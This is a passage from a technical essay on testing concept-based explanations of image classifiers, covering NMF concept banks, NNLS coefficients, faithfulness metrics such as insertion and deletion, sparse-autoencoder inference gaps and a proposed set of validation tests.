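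Bhusal and colleagues show that the constant in the bound depends on the head and can be arbitrarily large. Their example multiplies all the logits by a fixed gain. A gain of 10 makes the change in every logit 10 times larger without changing the reconstruction error. The gain is fixed for any particular network, so the bound still holds, but nobody can work out the gain from the reconstruction error alone.

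The top class is guaranteed to stay the same only if the bound is smaller than the network's original lead over every other class. For classes A and B, the bound is ‖c_A − c_B‖ ‖e‖ = 3 × 1.22 = 3.67. This is larger than the original lead of 2, so there was no guarantee, and the prediction did change. With the relative errors that Fel and colleagues measured, I don't expect the guarantee to cover many images. Running the head on Wu takes almost no compute and gives the actual change.

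### FACE

FACE tries to fix the problem while learning the bank. It adds the KL divergence to the NMF objective, with a weight λ:

minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖²_F + λ · KL(h(A)‖h(UWᵀ)) over U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0.

Ordinary NMF favours directions that explain much of the activation, whether or not the head uses them. The extra term penalises concept banks whose reconstructions change the network's predictions.

Bhusal and colleagues showed that reconstruction can change the model's prediction. They used images that ResNet-34 classified correctly, so any loss of accuracy had to come from the reconstruction. For the COCO class "train", only 40% of CRAFT's reconstructions kept the correct label, while all of FACE's did. For "English springer", all the methods kept the label, but CRAFT and ICE still had a high KL divergence.

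Their averages for 10 ImageNet classes, with 25 concepts each, show that the error and the KL divergence can rank methods in opposite orders:

| Method | Squared error, ResNet-34 | KL, ResNet-34 | Squared error, MobileNetV2 | KL, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.117 | 0.469 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.191 | 0.400 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.180 | 0.221 |

On both networks, ICE has the lowest reconstruction error and the highest KL divergence. ICE normally factorizes activations at single locations, while CRAFT factorizes activations from pooled crops, so the errors may not be measured on the same activations.

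FACE's advantage over CRAFT is small on ResNet-34 and large on MobileNetV2, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the KL penalty. In a sweep over the penalty's weight λ on 10,000 ImageNet images, the mean KL divergence was 0.302 at every value from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵, and higher at every larger value. A weight of 10⁻²⁵ is far too small to affect the calculation, so the penalty never reduced the divergence in that sweep. The starting point had a large effect for the class "golf", where replacing a random start with one computed from the data reduced the KL divergence from 1.49 to 0.09. In another experiment, the penalty did better than a squared error on the logits, with a KL divergence of 0.220 rather than 0.315.

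Even a KL divergence of 0.302 is a substantial change. In the same sweep, an average of about 27 percentage points of probability moved between classes.

FACE's drawbacks include a somewhat higher reconstruction error in several of the tests and a λ that needs tuning for each dataset. Bhusal and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet and COCO but 10⁵ for CelebA, a dataset of faces. Learning a bank from 1,500 images took about 26 seconds on an older graphics card, after 6 seconds of preparation. Bhusal and colleagues didn't test whether people still recognise the concepts.

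They also don't describe any held-out images for these scores. The formulas use the coefficients U that each method learned together with its bank, so the scores measure how well a bank preserves predictions on its own training data. FACE learned those coefficients with the KL penalty, which plain NNLS on a new image doesn't include, even if the bank came from FACE.

One could keep the penalty for new images by solving

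minimise ½‖a − Wu‖² + λ · KL(h(a)‖h(Wu)) over u ≥ 0.

With W fixed and a linear head, this problem is still convex, because the KL term is convex in the logits and the logits are a linear function of u plus a bias. But the KL penalty can't make up for a direction missing from the bank. In the running example, every mixture of the two concepts favours class B or leaves the classes tied, so the penalty can only shrink the mixture. With λ = 1, the saw blade's coefficient falls from 1.5 to 1.18 and the KL divergence falls from 1.16 to 0.94, but the model still assigns the reconstruction to the wrong class. Correcting this requires adding a concept vector with a nonzero third entry to the bank.

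### Why agreement is often nearly perfect

Akash and colleagues call their method of building a bank from named concepts LAD, for language-anchored decomposition. They compared it with the earlier methods on 500 ImageNet classes, using ResNet-34:

| Method | Agreement | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 1.000 | 0.902 | 0.973 |
| FACE | 0.998 | 0.939 | 0.952 |
| ICE | 0.997 | 0.545 | 0.907 |
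| CRAFT | 0.976 | 0.808 | 0.918 |

CRAFT's reconstructions changed about one prediction in 42, and LAD's changed almost none. All the methods used the same data splits, but Akash and colleagues don't say whether the scored images were separate from those used to build the banks. The results therefore can't establish how well the banks work on new images, and the older experiment by Zhang and colleagues is still better evidence of that.

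Agreement is also an easy test for a bank learned from one class. All its vectors come from images that the network assigns to that class, so most mixtures of them probably lead to the same prediction. A bank whose only vector was the average activation of the class could score close to 1.000 while giving every image the same explanation. Comparing a bank's agreement with this one-vector baseline would show how much the concepts add to agreement.

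The experiments with LAD support this suspicion. Agreement was 1.000 with 10, 25, 50 and 100 concepts, and also for ordinary NMF on the same activations, even though the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. Perfect agreement is therefore little reassurance. A low score is still a warning, as on MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones, where agreement was 0.839 for CRAFT and 0.856 for FACE, compared with 0.999 for LAD.

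The test gives no information about the concepts unless everything the head uses comes from the reconstruction. When Akash and colleagues applied LAD to a vision transformer, they replaced the patch vectors with reconstructions but left the class token unchanged. The head uses the class token, which already carried information from the original image. Agreement was 0.98, but deleting the concepts had almost no effect, with a deletion score of 0.02.

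### Inserting and deleting concepts

Insertion and deletion test whether the concepts ranked as important affect the prediction. Deletion starts from the full reconstruction, sets the coefficient of the most important concept to zero, runs the result through the head, and repeats this with the next concept until none remain. Insertion starts from zero and adds the concepts back, most important first. Plotting the network's score or accuracy at each step gives a curve, and the area under the curve summarizes it as a single number.

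The direction of the deletion score differs between papers. Fel and colleagues report the area under the curve, so a lower number is better. Bhusal and colleagues report the average fall in accuracy,

(1/(r + 1)) · Σ (accuracy₀ − accuracy_k), summed over k = 1 to r,

so a higher number is better, as it is in the LAD results. Here accuracy_k is the accuracy after deleting k concepts.

In the LAD comparison, LAD scores best on insertion and FACE scores best on deletion. Akash and colleagues say this is because FACE can use any direction that affects the decision, including ones that no phrase describes. ICE restores predictions well on insertion but scores only 0.545 on deletion. One likely reason is that its concepts duplicate one another, so the prediction changes little until most of them are removed.

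A bad reconstruction also lowers the deletion score, however good the concepts are. Accuracy can't fall by more than its starting value, so CRAFT's agreement of 0.839 on MobileNetV3 limits its deletion score to about the same value. The actual score was 0.804, close to that maximum, so CRAFT's concepts mattered a great deal to the predictions that the reconstruction preserved.

These tests don't refit the other coefficients after a deletion. Suppose the activation is (1.5, 2, 0), the coefficients are 1 for the saw blade and 0.5 for the tree trunk, and the class uses only the second entry. Deleting the saw blade reduces the logit from 2 to 1. Refitting the tree trunk with NNLS would raise its coefficient to 1.1 and the logit to 2.2, which is higher than the original 2. The usual test therefore measures the effect of one term in the mixture, but doesn't show that the network needs the saw blade,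 since a very similar vector could replace it.

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) reject deletion tests altogether. They argue that setting a coefficient to zero may not remove the concept cleanly and may produce an activation unlike any the network normally computes, so the output may not mean much. Both objections apply here. The final step of every deletion test, and the first of every insertion test, gives the head a vector of zeros, so its output depends only on its biases.

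The SURF paper also criticizes running reconstructions through the head. Such a test ignores the importance scores, so it can't detect wrong ones, and it hides a calculation too complicated for a reader of the explanation to do mentally. The paper's sanity check gradually replaces explanations with random ones, which should lower any measure of faithfulness. The earlier reconstruction tests failed this check. SURF, the paper's alternative, predicts the outputs from the concept scores and importances with a simple linear formula, and counts the errors on all classes. By this measure, many methods with convincing pictures were unfaithful.

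For a linear head, the logit split answers part of this criticism. It uses the coefficients and the class weights, a reader can add up the terms, and it works for every class. It also includes the residual, which insertion and deletion do not. In the running example, deleting the saw blade from the real activation instead of the reconstruction leaves the residual, (0.5, −0.5, 1). Class A then has a logit of 2.5 and class B has −1, so class A's lead over class B grows. The residual has a negative entry, which ReLU never produces, so the result would be hard to interpret with a non-linear head.

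## Checking whether the coefficients mean what their labels say

The checks so far concern the mixture as a whole. Even if a mixture fits closely, is the only solution and preserves the prediction, its coefficients can still be wrong, for example when the image contains something the bank lacks.

### When the bank lacks a concept

Suppose a photograph contains two units of saw blade, one unit of tree trunk and one unit of glove, but the running bank has no vector for gloves. If the glove's vector is (0, 1, 1), the activation is

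2w₁ + w₂ + (0, 1, 1) = (3, 5, 1).

NNLS returns the coefficients (1, 2), which are half the true amount of saw blade and twice the true amount of tree trunk. Even so, only 3% of the squared length is left unexplained, a far better fit than in the running example.

Both concept vectors have a third entry of zero, so the bank can express only the glove's first two entries. These match w₂ − w₁, which is why the glove adds a unit of tree trunk and removes a unit of saw blade. In general, suppose the image contains an amount c of a missing concept m. If the active set S stays the same, the active coefficients shift by

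c(W_SᵀW_S)⁻¹W_Sᵀm.

These are the coefficients that ordinary least squares would give to c units of the missing concept. Some can be negative, because the non-negativity constraint applies to the final coefficients, not to the shift.

The residual shows only the part of m that the active vectors can't express. If the glove's vector were (2, 3, 0), which is w₁ + w₂, a picture of nothing but a glove would get one unit each of saw blade and tree trunk. The fit would be perfect and the solution unique, but both labels would be wrong. A missing concept is guaranteed not to change the other coefficients if its vector is perpendicular to every vector in the bank. For non-negative vectors, that means it must be zero wherever any of them is non-zero, which is unlikely in a real network.

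### The astronaut and the ski pants

The image of an astronaut that the network misclassified as a shovel, and that was explained by "dirt" and "ski pants", may be an example of this substitution. Fel and colleagues think the network had probably never seen an astronaut's trousers in training.

This photograph can get the same large ski pants coefficient for either of two reasons. The network may produce nearly the same activation for the suit as for ski pants, in which case the explanation correctly describes the network's mistake. Or the network may produce a different activation, and NNLS uses the ski pants vector because the bank has nothing closer.

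With this bank, the method would explain even a photograph of a beagle as a mixture of dirt, trousers and other things found near shovels. The astronaut result therefore supports only the narrower claim that, among the concepts in this bank, dirt and ski pants had the most influence on the reconstruction's shovel score.

The importance score can't show which of the two readings is right either. Fel and colleagues multiply the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1, pass the resulting mixtures through the head, and measure how much of the output's variance involves each concept (the total Sobol index). Every mixture is made from concepts in the bank, so if ski pants are standing in for a spacesuit, the score measures the influence of the ski pants concept.

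The residual at the locations of the trousers gives some evidence of whether the network treats the suit as ski pants. If it does, the bank should fit those locations about as well as it fits real ski pants in held-out photographs, so an unusually large residual would count against that reading. One could also add concept vectors from other classes and solve again. If the ski pants coefficient shrinks and a vector for, say, a padded jacket takes its place, the first explanation depended on the choice of bank. If the coefficient stays, the explanation is somewhat better supported, though the right concept may still be missing from the bank, since ImageNet has no astronaut class.

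### Inference error and bank error

Coefficients can be wrong for two reasons. In an inference error, the bank contains the right vectors but the method finds the wrong amounts, as clipping does in the running example. In a bank error, vectors are missing, merged or otherwise wrong, so even a perfect solver returns misleading amounts.

Research on sparse autoencoders has separated the two most clearly. The encoder computes all the coefficients with one matrix multiplication and a simple function such as ReLU. This is called amortised inference, because training one encoder replaces solving a new problem for every input. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's coefficients and the best ones for the same bank.

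O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that such an encoder can't recover every sparse code. The proof assumes that the bank has more concepts than dimensions, that any two concepts can be active together, and that the bank meets a condition under which a better method could recover the codes.

Suppose the codes are non-negative, and let G be the r-by-r matrix that turns the true coefficients into the encoder's outputs before ReLU. The coefficients reach the encoder only through the activation, which has p entries, so G has rank at most p. When the input is one unit of concept i, output i must be 1, so G_ii = 1. When the input is one unit each of concepts i and j, output i must still be 1, so 1 + G_ij = 1 and G_ij = 0. This holds for every pair, so G is the identity matrix, which has rank r. Since r is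 larger than p, no such encoder exists.

The theorem is about perfect recovery of every possible code. It doesn't quantify the gap, and it doesn't contradict earlier proofs that an encoder can recover most random codes with high probability. It also doesn't cover encoders with several layers or methods that solve each input separately, so it places no limit on NNLS.

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues mixed 3 of 16 concepts at a time in 8 dimensions. They gave each method the true bank and correlated its coefficients with the true ones. An encoder with an extra layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one. The best method started from the standard encoder's coefficients and then optimised them for each input. When the methods also had to learn the bank, optimising the coefficients for each input separately beat the autoencoder for almost every combination of sizes, especially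 where recovery should be possible in theory.

The fixed-bank tests by Choi and colleagues cover both kinds of error at a more realistic scale. The synthetic activations have 768 entries, and each is a mix of about 60 random vectors from a bank of about 3,000 to 12,000. Each autoencoder learned its bank from a million activations. In this table, similarity is the average cosine between the learned vectors and their true counterparts, correlation is between the coefficients and the true ones, and fit is the explained variance. Arrows show the change from the results with the encoder's coefficients to the results with the new ones.

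| Autoencoder | Vectors | Similarity of bank | Correlation | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,000 | 0.983 | 0.833 → 0.975 | 0.659 → 0.885 |
| ReLU | 6,000 | 0.970 | 0.780 → 0.962 | 0.633 → 0.872 |
| ReLU | 9,000 | 0.777 | 0.555 → 0.672 | 0.434 → 0.585 |
| ReLU | 12,000 | 0.367 | 0.157 → 0.168 | 0.268 → 0.249 |
| TopK | 3,000 | 0.982 | 0.862 → 0.947 | 0.812 → 0.920 |
| TopK | 6,000 | 0.810 | 0.611 → 0.669 | 0.646 → 0.699 |
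| TopK | 9,000 | 0.227 | 0.048 → 0.048 | 0.403 → 0.427 |
| TopK | 12,000 | 0.181 | 0.023 → 0.023 | 0.400 → 0.423 |

In the first row, the encoder's correlation was 0.833, and better inference closed 85% of the gap to 1. In the fourth row, better inference closed about 1% of the gap, so nearly all of the error came from the bank.

The last row shows that a better fit doesn't guarantee accurate coefficients. Solving again improved the fit from 0.400 to 0.423, but the coefficients were still almost unrelated to the true ones. Of the two largest banks, the TopK bank explains more variance than the ReLU bank (0.423 against 0.249), but its coefficients are much further from the true ones. A better fit also doesn't ensure that the reconstruction preserves the model's prediction, as Bhusal and colleagues found for NMF banks.

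The ReLU runs used an L1 penalty and the TopK runs kept the number of active concepts at 60, so these solutions are not plain NNLS. The runs needed some limit of this kind because a bank with at least four times as many random signed vectors as dimensions almost certainly fails the half-space condition. The experiment therefore shows how the two errors differ, but its numbers don't apply to a bank of 25 non-negative vectors.

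### Concepts that split

A bank can also have too many vectors for one concept. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, found that autoencoders often use different vectors for neighbouring patches of the same object. The map of a "grass" concept then has holes in the middle of the lawn, where a different vector is active instead.

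They attribute the problem to the training objective, which scores each patch separately. Shuffling the patches of an image shuffles the coefficients in the same way and leaves the objective's total value unchanged, so the objective can't favour a concept that covers a whole region. NNLS at every location has the same property. Their alternative rewards agreement between neighbouring patches. It recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings, though its fit was somewhat worse.

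Splitting isn't always an error, though. In a CLIP model, Choi and colleagues found five vectors that resembled a single "beer bottle" vector from an ordinary autoencoder but responded to more specific things, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Similarly, a "golden retriever" vector in a small bank corresponded to six vectors in a bank four times as large, for features such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. A low coefficient on "fur" in the large bank and a high one on "golden retriever" in the small bank could both be right.

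One way to tell useful detail from fragmentation is to show people crops from two related vectors and ask them to describe the difference. If they can't, it is safer to report the sum of the two contributions under one label.

### Variation between banks

Different banks can fit the same training data equally well. Suppose we fit NMF to crops with the activations (3, 4, 0), (2, 3, 0) and (3, 5, 0). The running bank reproduces all three exactly, with the coefficients (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2). A bank with the vectors (3, 4, 0) and (3, 5, 0) also reproduces them exactly.

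For the new activation (1.5, 2, 0), the running bank gives (1, 0.5) and the other bank gives (0.5, 0). Both fits are perfect, but the first uses two concepts and the second uses one. No rescaling or reordering turns the first bank into the second. The training crops fill only part of the running bank's cone, so its edges can move without affecting the fit.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that NMF solutions aren't guaranteed to be unique, but report low variance between runs. They cite insertion and deletion curves computed with five random seeds and 100,000 images per seed. Similar curves show that removing the most important concepts affected the predictions by similar amounts in each run, but showing that the runs found the same concepts would require matching the vectors.

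Other studies do compare the vectors. One example is the stability test of NMF, PCA and K-means that also appears in Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025). *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025) splits a set of face photographs in half, adds noise to one half and runs NMF on both. The basis images agreed less as the number of components rose to 72. Different random seeds also gave different solutions on the same photographs.

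*CPG-PAD* (2026) reports strong agreement between runs for a system that detects fake faces, such as a printed photograph held up to a camera. When the 15 Semi-NMF concepts were matched between runs, the average cosine similarity was 97.1% for the five best matches and 84.4% for all 15. But the method's starting point is deterministic, so changing the random seed had no effect. The comparison shows how the concepts respond to a change in the method's settings, and doesn't test a different starting point or different images.

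**Autoencoders across seeds.** Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning, Choi and colleagues' method for learning banks that agree across training runs, alternates between L1 coding with refitting and updating the bank. The update penalises very similar vectors that are active on the same input.

They trained it three times in each of 36 settings on four vision and language models. The vectors from different runs had an average similarity of 0.84, and their coefficients had a correlation of 0.78. Six kinds of autoencoder averaged about 0.71 and 0.57 on the same measures. On CLIP with about 12,000 vectors, roughly 9,000 had a close match in the other runs, compared with 4,000 for an ordinary ReLU autoencoder. The coefficients agreed less than the vectors did, so comparing only the vectors would overstate how reproducible an explanation is.

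Agreement between runs is good evidence that the concepts are right, but not proof. In the synthetic tests, agreement on coefficients correlated at 0.99 with recovery of the true coefficients. But duplicates can raise agreement without improving the bank. On CLIP, a version without the refitting step or the similarity penalty scored 0.84 for agreement between vectors, compared with 0.78 for the full method. Three quarters of the first version's vectors were duplicates, while the full method had about one duplicate in 12,000. Duplicates should therefore be removed before comparing banks. Runs could also agree on a wrong concept if the training images always show two things together, such as shovels and snow.

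### Labels come from the strongest examples

People name a concept by looking at the crops with its largest coefficients. Most new images will have smaller coefficients, and the label may not fit them. If the top crops for a concept all show ski pants but the middle ones show any dark fabric, a moderate coefficient is not evidence of ski pants. O'Neill and colleagues raise the same concern about language models. A simple remedy is to look at crops with a range of coefficients before choosing a name.

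Fel and colleagues tested whether people see a common theme in a concept's crops. Each participant looked at five crops from one class and tried to find the one that belonged to a different concept. Machine learning experts were right 70% of the time and other people 61%, compared with 20% for random guessing. This suggests the concepts were fairly coherent, but people missed the odd one out in about a third of the trials.

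A stricter test is to predict the coefficient from the label. O'Neill and colleagues did this for the language model GPT-2. One copy of GPT-4o read the passages that activated a feature most and wrote a description. Another copy used the description to predict which new passages would activate the feature. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the median score was about 0.6 for the autoencoder, 0.6 for a method that solves each input separately, and 0.83 for an encoder with an extra layer. Solving for each input doesn't automatically produce concepts that are easier to label, though O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they trained that method poorly. The same test would work with held-out crops and human judges.

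### Whether one bank contains another's concepts

The NNLS test for whether one bank can recover another's concept also works with concepts people have labelled. Rocchi and colleagues took their reference vectors from concept bottleneck models, which learn to predict human-chosen concepts and then use those predictions to classify the image. For each reference vector v_i, they found the closest non-negative mixture of an autoencoder's vectors, with an L1 penalty. Their coverage score is the total squared length of these mixtures divided by the total squared length of the reference vectors. Without the penalty, a score of 1 would mean the bank's cone contains every reference concept.

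They also measured how well a linear formula could predict the reference model's concept scores from the autoencoder's coefficients. On ImageNet, the two measures disagreed about whether training helped:

| Network | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | Prediction (R²), trained | Prediction (R²), random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
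| DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

Random banks covered far more of the reference concepts than trained ones did. Rocchi and colleagues explain that random vectors point in more varied directions and so have a wider cone. They also say that the random cone contains the trained one. The random banks covered only 51% to 63% of the trained vectors, but the penalty lowers coverage even for vectors inside the cone, so these figures can't confirm or refute that claim. A clearer reason for the random banks' higher coverage is that they have twice as many random signed vectors as dimensions, which gives each bank an even chance of failing the half-space condition. If it fails, its cone fills the whole space and contains every concept, including meaningless ones.

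Containment also doesn't mean that the bank has a vector for the concept. Rocchi and colleagues prove this by showing that two vectors on either side of a third can combine to produce it, although neither points in its direction.

High coverage can therefore be a problem for someone reading the labels. When a missing concept lies inside the cone, as the second glove vector did, the other vectors can reconstruct it and leave no residual to show that it is missing. A label is more trustworthy if a single vector in the bank is close to the reference concept and its coefficient rises and falls with that concept across images.

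### A test procedure

These six tests can find different faults, but no single test can establish that a coefficient measures the concept its label names. Published evidence from related methods supports three of the tests. The other three follow from the mathematics of NNLS and the assumption that concepts combine additively.

| Test | What a failure suggests | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures with known coefficients | The solver is wrong, the solution isn't unique, or the concepts overlap too much | Published for sparse autoencoder banks |
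| Images of other classes | The coefficient responds to something broader than its label | Mathematics |
| Random banks | The score doesn't depend on having learned concepts | Published for containment |
| Removing one concept and solving again | Other concepts can replace it | Mathematics |
| Refitting the bank on resampled data | The concept depends on the sample or the starting point | Published for several kinds of bank |
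| Editing the concept out of the image | The coefficient depends on the surroundings or on another concept | Mathematics |

**Known mixtures.** One test is to choose coefficients u, compute Wu, and check that the solver returns u. The next step is to add a realistic disturbance, such as the residual of a held-out crop. For example, the coefficients (1, 0.5) give the activation (1.5, 2, 0). Adding the residual from the running example, (0.5, −0.5, 1), gives (2, 1.5, 1), for which NNLS returns (1.75, 0). The tree trunk's coefficient has fallen from 0.5 to 0, although the change is well within the stability bound. Repeating this with many residuals shows how large an error to expect for each concept. The test can't detect a bad bank, because it assumes the bank is right.

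We can test a label on images with and without the concept, including near misses from other classes. For "ski pants", the near misses could be jeans, waterproof trousers and spacesuits. We divide each coefficient by the length of the image's activation vector, so that strong activations don't dominate, and calculate how often an image with ski pants scores higher than one without. A result near 50% means that the coefficient predicts the label no better than chance.

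A positive coefficient is not enough to show that an image contains the labelled concept, because even an image with none of the bank's concepts will usually get at least one positive coefficient. If a non-negative activation shares a non-zero entry with at least one of the bank's vectors, their inner product is positive. The all-zero solution then fails the optimality conditions, so at least one concept must be active.

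One control is to replace the learned bank of concept vectors with a random one and repeat the other measurements. Shuffling the entries of each concept vector keeps its length and number of zeros, but the learned bank may outperform the shuffled one too easily. A harder comparison uses the activations of r randomly chosen training crops as the bank. If this bank fits held-out images and predicts the labels as well as the learned one, NMF has added little.

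In a related check, Fel and colleagues randomised the network's weights instead of the bank. The three main concepts for "chain saw" then mostly reflected the colours of the crops. This shows that CRAFT's usual concepts depend on what the network has learned, but it doesn't show that people have named them correctly.

One test is to delete a concept vector, solve again, and see which coefficients rise. If the remaining concepts stay active and no others enter, deleting concept j increases the squared error by u_j²d_j², where d_j is the length of the part of w_j perpendicular to the other active vectors. For the activation (1.5, 2, 0), removing the saw blade raises the unexplained share from 0% to only 3.2%, so a small part of the activation determines whether the solution uses the saw blade or more tree trunk.

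Removing a concept also simulates a bank that lacks it. Repeating this for every concept, on images known to contain it, produces a list of likely substitutes. If removing "ski pants" always increases the coefficient for "jeans", ski pants would probably appear as "jeans" in explanations from a bank that lacks them.

One check is to learn the bank again from different subsets of the photographs and with different random seeds, match the vectors one to one between banks, and compare their coefficients on the same held-out images. Comparing the coefficients matters more than comparing the vectors, because a small change in two overlapping vectors can change their coefficients a lot.

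A high cosine similarity between vectors from two runs does not by itself show that they represent the same concept. In the running example, the saw blade and tree trunk vectors have a cosine of 0.95, so a cut-off of 0.9 would treat them as the same concept. Matches between runs should be clearly closer than matches between different concepts in one bank. Random directions are too lenient a baseline for NMF, since even unrelated non-negative vectors often have a high cosine.

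**Editing the image.** We can remove the saw blade from the photograph with an image editor, fill in the background, and run the encoder and NNLS again. If the label is right, the saw blade's coefficient should fall much more than it does after an edit of the same size elsewhere in the picture. If it hardly changes, it may depend on the sawdust or the person holding the saw. As with occlusion, other coefficients may rise even when the labels are right. It also helps to try several ways of filling in the background.

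For the astronaut, one edit could put real ski pants on the figure and another could replace the suit's trousers with jeans. If the network treats the suit as ski pants, the first edit should leave both the coefficient and the activation at those locations almost unchanged. If the coefficient stays the same but the activation changes a lot, the network distinguishes the suit from real ski pants in a way the label doesn't show.
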